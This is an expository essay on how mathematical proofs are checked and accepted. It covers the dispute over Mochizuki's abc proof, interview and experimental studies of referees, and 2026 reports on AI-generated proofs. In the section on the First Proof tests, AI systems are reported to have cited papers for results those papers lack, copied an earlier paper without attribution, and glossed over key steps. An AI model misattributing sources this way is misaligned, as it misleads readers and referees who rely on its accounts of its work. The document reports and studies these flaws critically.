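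In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They came to more than 500 pages, and fill over 700 in the journal that later published them. His theory, which he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, uses terms such as "Hodge theaters", "prime strips" and "log-shells". The papers also depend on much of his earlier work. In *Fukugen* (2016), Ivan Fesenko, one of his main supporters, called him a leading figure in anabelian geometry, the subfield that reconstructs geometric objects from their symmetry groups. Fesenko had good reason to do so, because Mochizuki had proved some of the subfield's main theorems.

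Project LANA (2026), a group that has been trying to formalize the argument in Lean, gives an unusually short account of the strategy. Mochizuki needs an upper bound on a number *h*, the height, which measures the size of a curve related to the triple. Suppose he can show that multiplying *h* by some whole number *N* ≥ 2 barely increases it, so that *Nh* ≤ *h* + *C* for a fairly small *C*. Then *h* is at most *C*/(*N* − 1).

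Multiplying the height by *N* corresponds to raising numbers to the *N*th power, which preserves multiplication but not addition. For example, (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 and 2² + 3² is 13. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, explains that he therefore glues together two separate copies of the number system by their multiplication only. An algorithm then uses what the copies share to reconstruct parts of both inside a "common container", with some imprecision. If the imprecision is small, the two heights are almost equal.

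A few colleagues, including Go Yamashita and Yuichiro Hoshi, studied the papers and wrote surveys, and there were workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Most outside experts still couldn't tell what they had to check or say what was wrong. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, observed that mathematicians were reluctant to object because they could not point to a definite error (Quanta Magazine, 2018).

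### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, a German expert on anabelian geometry, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof. Their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, locates the problem near the end of the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Everything else depends on the inequality that this corollary supplies.

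Their point can be put in a few lines of algebra. Let *Q* be the size of an object built from the curve, and let *D* stand for terms that the conjecture allows in an upper bound. The gluing relates this object to others of size *Q*, 4*Q*, 9*Q* and so on. If there are three of them, the average size is 14*Q*/3, and Mochizuki's inequality is roughly

−*Q* ≤ 2*D* − 14*Q*/3.

Rearranging gives 11*Q*/3 ≤ 2*D*, which is the kind of bound he wants. The whole benefit comes from the factors 1, 4 and 9.

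The sizes are real numbers, but the theory contains several copies of the real line, so we must specify how a unit in one copy corresponds to a unit in another. Scholze and Stix drew the copies as a loop of six. If the factors 4 and 9 are kept, a number carried around the loop comes back multiplied by them, so the identifications contradict one another. Making the identifications consistent removes the factors, and the inequality becomes −*Q* ≤ 2*D* − *Q*, or 0 ≤ 2*D*, which is true but gives no bound on *Q*.

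On the last day of the visit, Mochizuki answered that the loop does close, up to a certain "blurring". Scholze and Stix thought the blurring would have to be about as large as the factors themselves, which would also leave nothing useful.

Scholze and Stix had simplified Mochizuki's theory drastically, for example by treating identical copies of an object as the same object. They admitted that this might seem to throw away the interesting mathematics. But they said that Mochizuki had accepted some of the simplifications and had not convinced them that the others were illegitimate. They also said that the problem would remain if they restored all the details.

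In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) rejected almost all of this. He wrote that the loop never occurs in his proof and that Scholze and Stix created it by treating number systems that he keeps apart as the same. His proof, he wrote, puts both objects into one container, where a single measure of volume applies, so there are no copies of the real line to reconcile. He added that one can make any argument contradict itself by confusing things that are distinct in it. He also denied having agreed that Scholze and Stix understood the deeper parts of the theory.

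One specific disagreement is over whether the proof needs symmetry groups. Scholze and Stix could not find a point where it does, since one of Mochizuki's own theorems shows that in this setting the groups and the curves carry the same information. Mochizuki replied that the groups have a symmetry between the two sides of the gluing that the number systems lack, and challenged them to prove otherwise.

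His reply identifies a real weakness in their note, which is that the note doesn't rule out every version of the argument. But an author has to prove a disputed step even if his critics haven't shown that it can't be proved. Few specialists thought his reply proved it.

### Publication without agreement

The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki's institute runs the journal, and he was its chief editor, though a separate committee handled his submission. Publication changed few minds. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that the mathematical community had moved on and that only a small circle still defended the proof.

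The defenders thought that the sceptics had not done the reading. Woit reports in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Fesenko wanted people to disregard experts who had not studied the theory continuously for two years. Two years may be a fair estimate of the work involved, but this rule would leave the verdict to people who were hopeful enough about the theory to study it for that long. Mochizuki describes the same problem from his side, saying that mathematicians won't study the papers seriously until they are confident that the theory is right. He thinks they can't become confident without studying them.

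Kirti Joshi, of the University of Arizona, argues that Mochizuki's theory lacks a way to produce the many different versions of arithmetic that it requires, and that his own theory provides them. Woit (2025) reports in *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that both Mochizuki and Scholze disagree with Joshi. Woit saw no point in discussing Joshi's proof among non-experts until another expert was convinced by it and could explain it.

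James Douglas Boyd interviewed Mochizuki at length in 2025 and came to share the doubts of Scholze and Stix. In a comment on Woit's post, he compares using separate copies to running the two halves of a faulty program on different computers so that neither reports an error. Mochizuki denounced Boyd's report. Boyd still hopes that other mathematicians will find uses for the anabelian geometry in the papers, whether or not they prove the abc conjecture.

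### An attempt to write the proof in Lean

Project LANA began preparing in 2023 under the Japanese mathematician Fumiharu Kato. Its five core members include Hoshi, who was on Mochizuki's side in the 2018 discussions, and Johan Commelin, who led the Lean check of Scholze's own proof. Nobuo Kawakami, a Japanese businessman, supports the project financially. In 2023 he offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in IUT.

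From February 2025 the group held intensive meetings about how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it. They kept running into the same obstacle, which they called the "wall", and in San Diego in February 2026 they stated it precisely. The obstacle concerns two ways to convert one copy of the real line into another. One uses the original curve directly. The other discards most of the information about the curve, rebuilds what it can with Mochizuki's algorithm, and depends on a choice that the algorithm leaves open. Project LANA believes that the corollary, and with it the abc conjecture, would follow if the two conversions agreed for at least one choice. The group has no proof that they do.

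Project LANA's interim report of July 2026 partly supports both sides. The project agrees with Scholze and Stix that their loop does not close and that forcing it to close would make the inequality too weak. It also agrees with Mochizuki that his intended argument does not go through the loop, because that argument compares two quantities on the same side of the gluing. It considers the missing equation "not manifestly false". Many members, but not all, think the original paper contains no proof that one could formalise.

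ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) states that the group is suspending judgment on whether there is a gap or its members have not understood the theory deeply enough. Woit (2026), however, concluded in *Various and Sundry* that the journal had published a proof with a gap, exactly where Scholze and Stix had pointed in 2018. One of his readers correctly objected that the two groups describe the problem differently, but both place it in the same few pages. The history of Heegner's proof shows that a gap readers see is not always fatal. Still, Hoshi was a member of Project LANA and Mochizuki answered its questions, and after well over a year neither had given the group an argument for the missing step that it could accept.

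Mochizuki has started a formalisation of his own. In his April 2026 progress report, he divides the work into five stages and places it early in the first. Skeleton code existed for the end of the disputed argument but was not yet ready for release. He sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate the logic of the theory, which he considers simple, and to protect it from misinterpretation.

A complete formal proof would settle the dispute in his favour, but the mathematician Timothy Chow points out in another comment on Woit's 2025 post that failure to produce one would not settle it against him. Lean can confirm a proof of the abc conjecture, or a disproof if there were one, but it cannot show that a particular text lacks the ideas for a proof. An author can therefore always say that the people formalising it were not good enough.

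Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture, working heavily with Claude, and had also solved many other famous problems in number theory. A Turkish news report, Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026), adds that he shared 41 Lean files but had not yet published the proofs. A proof by another route would establish that abc is true but, for the reason Chow gave, would not settle whether Mochizuki had proved it.

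### What came before each verdict

Reputation was a poor guide to these outcomes. De Branges had a record of mistakes by 1984 and Zhang had almost no record, while Mochizuki was among the most respected people in his subfield. Willingness to answer questions was also a poor guide, since Mochizuki rarely lectured abroad but replied to critics in great detail for years.

Specialists had something smaller to check first in all the accepted proofs, and people who had not worked with the author soon explained the argument in their own words. Mochizuki and several colleagues published numerical consequences of IUT in 2022, but these rely on the disputed corollary, so sceptics cannot use them as an independent test. Mochizuki's supporters say that a number of people understand the proof and have explained it. The sceptics reply that none of these explanations supplies the missing step.

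| Claim | Early partial results | Author answered questions | Readers who could explain it independently | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Branges, Bieberbach conjecture (1984) | Computer tests supported the key inequality for about 30 coefficients | Yes, in the Leningrad seminar | Yes, within months | Accepted in 1984 |
| De Branges, Riemann hypothesis (announced 2004) | None; a condition needed by the earlier approach failed | He issued revised manuscripts | None known | Not accepted |
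| Perelman, Poincaré conjecture (2002–2003) | The volume theorem that ruled out the cigar | Yes, on his 2003 lecture tour | Yes, three pairs of authors | Accepted by 2006 |
| Zhang, bounded gaps between primes (2013) | A slightly stronger theorem on how evenly primes are spread | Little need | Yes, within weeks | Accepted in about five weeks |
| Mochizuki, abc conjecture (2012) | None that avoid the disputed corollary | Yes, at length, but critics were not satisfied | Disputed | Published in 2021; no general acceptance by late 2026 |

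## How mathematicians read and referee: interviews and experiments since 2008

Twelve people refereed Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, and three pairs of mathematicians wrote out Perelman's argument in full. An ordinary paper usually gets one referee, who spends about eight to ten hours on it. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reports this figure from interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers. Greiffenhagen also collected 100 reports in which referees assessed whether a paper was correct.

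Some of the people he interviewed had spent 50 hours refereeing a paper, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Referees in other disciplines report spending two to six hours. Most of the editors worked for highly ranked journals, so the typical mathematics paper may get less attention than these figures suggest. Several of them said that lower-ranked journals hardly referee at all. One disagreed, saying that those journals ask less prominent mathematicians, who have more time.

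### Importance before correctness

Top journals have a proof checked only after someone has said that the result would be important if true, a judgment mathematicians call a quick opinion. In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen (2024) uses the same interviews to trace this practice to the early 2000s, when submissions were growing much faster than the number of experts willing to read them. Journals rejected most papers as not interesting enough, and it made little sense to have a referee check the details for months before rejecting a paper for that reason.

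An editor now sends the paper to a senior expert and asks for a few lines on how important it is if its proofs are correct. One editor expected this to take one to five minutes, and another thought half an hour was enough. The expert reads the introduction and skims the rest. If the expert's opinion is favourable, the editor asks a younger mathematician to check the proof. Editors at some journals estimate that a paper that gets this far has an 80–90% chance of acceptance. At others the chance is below half, because the second reader also judges importance.

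Editors need these opinions partly because they can't judge the papers themselves. A topologist told Greiffenhagen that he wasn't really an expert on 95% of the papers from his own area of topology. He knew who the experts were, but editors often don't know the younger people who could check the details, so they have to ask the experts for names.

Referees who write quick opinions often judge a paper by naming a journal it would suit. They also use their own knowledge as a standard. One judged a theorem to be new because he had not known it and could not prove it with his usual tools. This test is sensible for an expert, but it favours results whose value is visible from the introduction. Any number theorist could see from the first page of Zhang's paper that the theorem mattered. Ruffini's contemporaries, who were still hoping for a formula, might have quickly rejected his book. A few editors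 worried about this, and one said that the most important part of a technical paper may be hidden in the details.

Fast rejections have also encouraged more submissions, since authors now lose little by trying a top journal. One mathematician received three requests for quick opinions during his one-hour interview. Rejected authors often learn nothing about their proofs, because nobody has read them.

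### What a referee checks

The referees in Greiffenhagen's study rarely read a paper line by line. They look for its overall structure and then for the steps they would not know how to carry out themselves. One said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37, because he has thought about the problem before and knows where the difficulty must be. Zhang's referees could work this way.

Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious, such as a lemma that doesn't fit what they know from other papers, a theorem that seems too strong for the method, or writing that suddenly becomes vague. They spend much less time on what looks plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part very carefully, found it excellent, and simply believed the second part.

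This is an efficient use of a day, but it relies on knowing the subfield. A mathematician from another subfield would not know to start at page 37. Reading this way can also let through a mistake in a step that every specialist considers routine, as happened with Kempe's swaps.

Some referees certify that everything is correct, while others admit they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the structure of the argument. When a report with little detail arrives after a long wait, an editor may publish the paper anyway. Editors hold the author responsible for mistakes, though one said the author was 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

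Smaller studies had similar results. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) surveyed 13 editors, and only half of them expected referees to check all the details of a proof. Greiffenhagen also summarises a survey by Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber of 54 mathematicians, who differed over whether they checked every detail or trusted certain authors. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that they compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and usually examined closely only what surprised them. All these studies use small samples and rely on people describing their own habits, but nobody seems to have found a group of mathematicians who routinely check everything.

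Most journals use a single referee because, as one editor said, it would be a waste to duplicate so much effort. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that experts check a proof in different ways depending on their background and preferences, so a second referee would not just repeat the first one's work. According to the paper, many mathematicians want to hear that several experts have checked a result before they use it in their own proofs. Publication alone usually doesn't give them that assurance, since it shows only that one referee has checked the result.

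### Gaps are more common than errors

Referees told Greiffenhagen that they rarely find a mistake that destroys a proof. Far more often, they understand everything up to a certain line and everything after it, but cannot see how the author got from one to the other. One interviewee said that from the referee's point of view, a miracle happens at that spot.

A referee who reports a gap often doesn't know whether the problem is in the proof or in their own understanding. One referee wrote in a second report that he was no longer sure why he had objected, since the step now seemed straightforward. Usually the author can add an explanation, but occasionally the referee has raised a question the author had never considered.

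The best-known example is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the summer of 1993 one of the referees, Nick Katz, emailed him questions almost every day, and Wiles answered most of them easily. Then Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer, and it exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had earlier attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented this part of the proof, and had not noticed the flaw. Wiles needed more than a year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to get around it.

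Some cases end without a verdict. One mathematician studied a paper with a colleague for several weeks, and they believed it was wrong but could not find the mistake. An editor asked for quick opinions on another paper and got no replies. He later learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found an error, much as happened on a larger scale with Mochizuki's papers. Such doubts do not appear in print, so mathematicians in other subfields learn of them only if they happen to talk to the right people.

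### Twenty mathematicians and the same short proofs

Experts can easily miss things in long papers. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) tested whether mathematicians agree when the arguments are short and elementary. Eight active researchers, none of whom worked in number theory, thought aloud as they read arguments in elementary number theory. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock later gave 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University in England five of the same arguments and one from calculus.

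| Argument | Weber's eight mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's twelve |
|---|---|---|
| If 3 divides *n*², it divides *n*: confused proof by cases | All said invalid | All said invalid |
| Same theorem: clumsy proof by contradiction | 7 valid, 1 invalid | 7 valid, 5 invalid |
| Same theorem: very short proof with an unexplained step | 2 valid, 5 invalid, 1 undecided | 5 valid, 7 invalid |
| Same theorem: proof that assumes the conclusion | All said invalid | All said invalid |
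| Infinitely many primes of the form 4*k* + 1: proof using a false statement | All said invalid | All said invalid |
| The integral of 1/*x* is ln *x* + *c*: proof by a limit | Not used | 6 valid, 6 invalid |

All 20 mathematicians rejected the three arguments that contained clear mistakes, including one about primes whose conclusion is true. That proof relies on the claim that every number of the form 4*k* + 1 has a prime factor of the same form. The number 21 is a counterexample, because it equals 4 × 5 + 1 and its prime factors are 3 and 7.

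Weber's eight participants disagreed when a step was correct but unexplained. In the very short proof, this was the step from *n* × *n* = 3*x* to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*. The step is valid because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The same reasoning fails for 4, which divides 6 × 6 but not 6. Weber had told the participants that a student wrote the proof. All eight saw that the fact about primes was missing, but they were unsure whether the student was allowed to take it for granted. One said that he could not judge the proof without knowing what the class had already covered.

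The calculus proof starts from the rule that the integral of *xᵏ* is *x*^(*k*+1)/(*k* + 1) plus a constant, which fails at *k* = −1 because it divides by zero. Setting the constant to −1/(*k* + 1) gives (*x*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*k* + 1), which approaches ln *x* as *k* approaches −1. For *x* = 2 and *k* = −0.99 it is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693. One mathematician objected that many textbooks define the logarithm as the integral of 1/*x*, so it was unclear what the proof assumed. Another thought the proof was probably valid but had a lot of calculus "hidden under the hood".

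Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations. Some readers may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation would have settled the disagreement. Or they may have had different standards for how much an author may leave out. A larger study points towards different standards. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues showed 109 mathematicians the same argument from undergraduate calculus, and the mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who accepted the argument usually did not change their minds when they heard an objection.

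The disagreement has limits. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. According to figures quoted by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a proof that used a computer and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture, but agreement on the other three was over 98%. The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might not share their view of the two unusual proofs. So they mostly agree about familiar kinds of argument given in the usual detail. Specialists know how much detail is usual when they write for each other, but have to guess how much to give readers in another subfield.

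Mathematicians may agree less about what makes a proof good. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about the beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness of a single proof. As Hanna and Larvor describe the study, 112 mathematicians rated how well each of twenty adjectives fitted the proof, and their answers fell into three groups that were not significantly related to field or career stage. But in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021), 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of one proposition agreed very closely about which ones explained it best. Mathematicians probably find it easier to agree on which of two proofs is more illuminating than on whether a particular adjective fits one proof.

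### How they read, and what they do outside their own field

Most of Weber's participants said they get an overview of a proof before reading the details. Inglis and Alcock tested this by recording mathematicians' eye movements. If the mathematicians had skimmed first, they would have looked at the last line early on, but on average they reached it only after half of their reading time. This is a reason for caution about what referees say in interviews, although a 70-page paper needs an overview much more than a ten-line proof does.

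The recordings also showed that the mathematicians spent a smaller share of their time on formulas than 18 first-year students did (45% against 55%) and looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were working out the unstated reasons why one line follows from another. Readers from another subfield know how to do this too, but they will fail if the reason is something only the specialists know.

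Weber counted 225 occasions when one of his participants read a statement that needed some justification. They accepted 122 of these at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought. They worked out what amounted to a proof in 15 of those cases, found an informal reason in 33 and relied on examples in 19. The remaining 10 did not fit a pattern.

One statement was that 3*ᵃ* + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever *a* is even. A participant tried *a* = 2, got 10, and moved on. The statement is true, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 1 and so does every power of 9, but checking *a* = 2 does not prove it. Another participant tested a formula on *n* = 8, although the proof was about numbers that leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Yet the same people all caught the false statement in the argument about primes. They used examples to decide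 where to spend their effort, and seem to have done it well.

Weber also asked two of them how they read outside their own fields. An analyst said that he could trust his intuition in analysis, but had to check every step logically in a subject he didn't understand, such as number theory. An algebraic combinatorialist said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just believe the proof, especially if it was in print. Checking every step is possible with the one-page arguments in Weber's study, but it could take months with a 70-page paper, so in practice most people just believe the proof.

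### The author's name

Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote the paper, and many read work by established authors less carefully. An editor told Greiffenhagen that the system would break down if every paper had to meet the standard that referees apply to a new PhD. But a well-known author who moves into a new area gets closer scrutiny, and editors warn one another about authors who make frequent mistakes. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals, but a referee can often guess the author or find the paper online.

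In an experiment reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written them. Two of Weber's participants explained that when they find a strange step in a colleague's proof, they assume it is probably right and work hard to understand it, but in a student's proof they assume it is nonsense.

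Trusting a proof more because its author is experienced is reasonable on average, since experienced mathematicians make fewer mistakes than students. But it puts an unknown author with a correct and unusual proof, such as Heegner, at a disadvantage, and it makes mistakes by trusted mathematicians harder to catch. One editor thought the most difficult papers were those in which a very good mathematician gives a subtly wrong proof of a technical result that everybody expects to be true. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014), in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue more generally that mathematicians sometimes become highly confident because of examples or an author's authority, and sometimes are not fully convinced by a proof they have read.

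### Voevodsky's mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky, a Russian mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2002, had written papers of this kind. In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he described two of his own mistakes and how long they had lasted.

One of Voevodsky's mistakes was in the proof of a key lemma in a paper from the early 1990s that helped to lay the foundations of motivic cohomology, a part of algebraic geometry. From 1993 onwards, several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed the mistake. Voevodsky found it himself in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject in Princeton and Deligne took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma, but he proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications. The corrected argument appeared in 2006. Voevodsky concluded that people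 hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

The other mistake lasted even longer, although Carlos Simpson had pointed it out. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof that certain algebraic structures can describe every space, if one ignores differences that stretching and bending can remove. In October 1998 Simpson posted an argument that these structures cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere.

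Simpson could not say which step of the original proof was wrong. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Other mathematicians had two contradictory papers and no easy way to tell which was wrong. Voevodsky recalls that other mathematicians grew doubtful and stopped using the result, but that nobody challenged him or Kapranov, who both had strong reputations by then. He believed that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper.

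Voevodsky was arguing for proof assistants when he wrote the essay, so he had a reason to emphasise how badly ordinary checking had worked. Still, his explanation fits what referees say about themselves. Specialists used his paper on motivic cohomology for years, but skipped what looked routine. In the dispute with Simpson, specialists at least knew there was a problem. A mathematician from another subfield who came across the original paper would have found a published theorem by a Fields medallist, and nothing to suggest that the theorem was false.

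### How many published proofs are wrong?

Many discussions of mistakes in mathematics repeat the claim that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. It comes from the mathematician Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him this "somewhat in jest". The editor had not counted, and a flaw can be anything from a misprint to a false theorem. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. The list shows that mistakes are not unusual, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many proofs Lecat had looked at and how closely.

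Formal proofs allow a more careful count of errors in a few cases. Axiom's agents reportedly found 34 major discrepancies in the classification of finite simple groups, or about one for every 300 to 440 pages. That rate can't represent mathematics as a whole, because specialists had gone over the proof for decades. The theorem still turned out to be true, as did the Kepler conjecture, whose proof also needed corrections. Faulty proofs are much more common in papers than important theorems that are false.

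The editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed also thought that serious mistakes were rare. This view is best supported for papers that people use, because mathematicians typically discover a mistake when they try to apply a result or prove it another way. Authors often find the mistakes themselves. One editor noticed a serious error in his own paper while correcting the printer's proofs, after a leading journal had accepted it, and had to withdraw it. Mistakes in papers that nobody uses may go unnoticed indefinitely, so the number of known errors depends partly on how much people read.

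Another interviewee was supervising a doctoral student who had finished a result. As the student explained it at the blackboard, the supervisor saw that it could not be true. The student had checked all his own calculations, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake. The supervisor advised checking every paper one uses. At eight to ten hours per paper, checking a bibliography of 30 would take even a specialist 240 to 300 hours.

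## 2026: what makes AI-written proofs hard to read

A referee who gets stuck can ask the author, as Katz did when checking Wiles's proof. Even if the author can't help, the referee can assume that at least one person understood the argument when it was written. That assumption stopped being safe in 2026, when AI systems began to solve well-known open problems. Referees found some of the proofs almost ready to publish, but by October specialists were struggling to read AI proofs of conjectures they had worked on for years.

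### A disproof and a refereed test

In May a model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, in the sense that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the count stays below *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. A disproof must show that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points where the count reaches or exceeds *n* to that power.

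OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported in August that the disproof had already inspired further work, which suggests that other people could follow it. Counterexamples may also be easier to read than most proofs, because they usually give the reader a specific object to examine. In the essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026), a mathematician at the City University of New York, reports that in August the British Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes so far had mostly been counterexamples.

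First Proof, a project run by mathematicians to test AI systems on research problems, provides much better evidence about readability. For its second round, the project collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, each with a proof of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). It gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three academic "harnesses", programs that call a public model many times and combine the results. Thirty specialists then graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which, and at least two specialists read each solution.

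Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system solved a problem about random differential equations in a new way that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees repeatedly complained that the systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest ones, sometimes justifying a key claim only by "standard arguments". The systems also cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's contributor almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it.

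This pattern is particularly bad for specialists, because it makes a habit that works well on human papers unreliable. When a human author covers a step in half a sentence, it is usually because everyone in the subfield knows how to do it, so an experienced referee skips it and spends the time on something else. A referee who reads an AI proof this way may skip the only step that needed checking.

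Since June, the systems have improved more at mathematics than at writing. In the third batch, from October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that the best harness, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Exposition was still generally weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score. However, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, notes that four of ProofCouncil's answers got full marks for exposition.

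ProofCouncil is a harness built on Astra, so comparing them gives some idea of how much extra effort can fix. Referees thought that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run, and Astra alone cost $36. At least some of the bad scholarship therefore comes from how people use the model, and spending more can reduce it.

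### Tao's account of the problem

Tao made the same complaint in his August essay. He wrote that AI systems produce nearly flawless spelling and grammar, but dwell on trivial steps and rush through or even obscure the most interesting and novel ones. They often leave out how a result relates to earlier work, as well as an overview that would help a reader decide whether to go on.

More surprisingly, Tao claims that good writing can make a proof harder to learn from. Human authors leave traces of where they had trouble. They apologise for an ugly argument, state one lemma with unusual care, change notation halfway through, or visibly overwork a paragraph. Tao calls this "natural friction" and thinks it helps readers see where to slow down. Someone who polishes a proof with AI may remove these traces while fixing typos, so the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

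A proof may have only one of these two faults. The First Proof referees mostly reported the first, which better models or instructions might fix. The second, excessive polish, would become more of a problem as the writing improved. Tao's evidence for this problem is his own experience as a reader, and nobody seems to have tested whether people learn more from a proof with its friction left in. But his experience fits what referees told Greiffenhagen about slowing down when the writing suddenly becomes vague.

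Tao arrives at his five stages by asking what mathematicians want when they try to solve a problem and correcting each answer that turns out to be inadequate.

1. Proof generation. If solving problems were the whole aim, a wrong solution would look as good as a right one, and every well-known mathematician receives plenty of those by email.
2. Verification. This removes the wrong solutions but allows a correct proof that nobody understands. A website that collects Erdős's problems already had dozens of AI submissions in August. In many cases no expert had vouched for the proof, and some of the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.
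3. Exposition. Someone has to write the proof so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Digestion. Other mathematicians have to accept the result and build it into their own work, which an author can encourage but not do for them.
5. Canonical form. The result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". Lasker's theorem had reached this stage by the time its 98-page proof had shrunk to less than a page.

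Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages much more than the last two, so proofs will pile up in between. He calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed under scarcity, when finding a proof was the slow part and the person who found it could usually explain it. He acknowledges that long proofs and overworked referees were straining the system well before AI.

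Authors can help readers understand a proof by describing what they tried first and why it failed. AI companies have published few such accounts of their models' proofs. A proprietary model's output may show how the proof goes without showing which steps came only after many failed attempts.

### Euclid's theorems, proved again

AI proofs may be hard to read because the models reason differently from people, not just because they write badly. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference by asking three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. They compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation, which lists what each proof relies on.

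Three of the five runs used Claude Opus 4.6, one used Claude Fable 5.1 and one used GPT-6 Astra. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of everything it could cite: Euclid's definitions, postulates and common notions, and the earlier propositions. It did not receive Heath's proof or the proofs from other runs. It had to list every item it used.

Li and colleagues compared these lists by dividing the number of items two proofs share by the number that appear in either. For example, if Heath cites A, B and C, and a model cites A, B, D and E, they share two items out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. On average, the three Opus runs overlapped by about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of the AI citations were to the foundations (definitions, postulates and common notions), compared with 13% of Heath's.

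The paper calls this style "building from the ground up". In Euclid's first book, for example, Proposition 15 says that when two lines cross, opposite angles are equal. Its proof uses Proposition 13, which says that the angles on one side of a straight line add up to two right angles. A later proof can cite Proposition 15, or it can apply Proposition 13 twice and subtract. Both are correct, but a reader who knows the theorem about opposite angles will recognize it immediately in the first version and have to piece it together in the second. Roughly half of the extra AI citations were to results that the ones Heath cites depend on.

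However, much of the measured gap comes from citing the same argument at different levels of detail. Li and colleagues had an AI judge sort the proofs into types, and human experts checked part of its work. In the Opus runs, about 68% of the proofs followed Heath's logical path in finer or coarser detail, and another 5% matched his citations exactly. Only about 27% took a different route. If Heath cites four propositions, and a model gives the same proof but also cites four common notions that he left unstated, the overlap falls to 0.5. The instruction to list everything also encourages such differences, although the pattern survived changes to the prompt.

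By a rough estimate, 70% of Opus's extra citations are bookkeeping. Heath's text has 1,889 citations and an average Opus run has about 3,575. If 13% of Heath's citations and 40% of Opus's go to foundations, then foundations account for about 1,180 of the 1,690 extra citations. The rest are citations of earlier theorems, which Opus cites about 30% more often than Heath does. So there is probably a real difference in style, but it is much smaller than 0.68 against 0.37 suggests.

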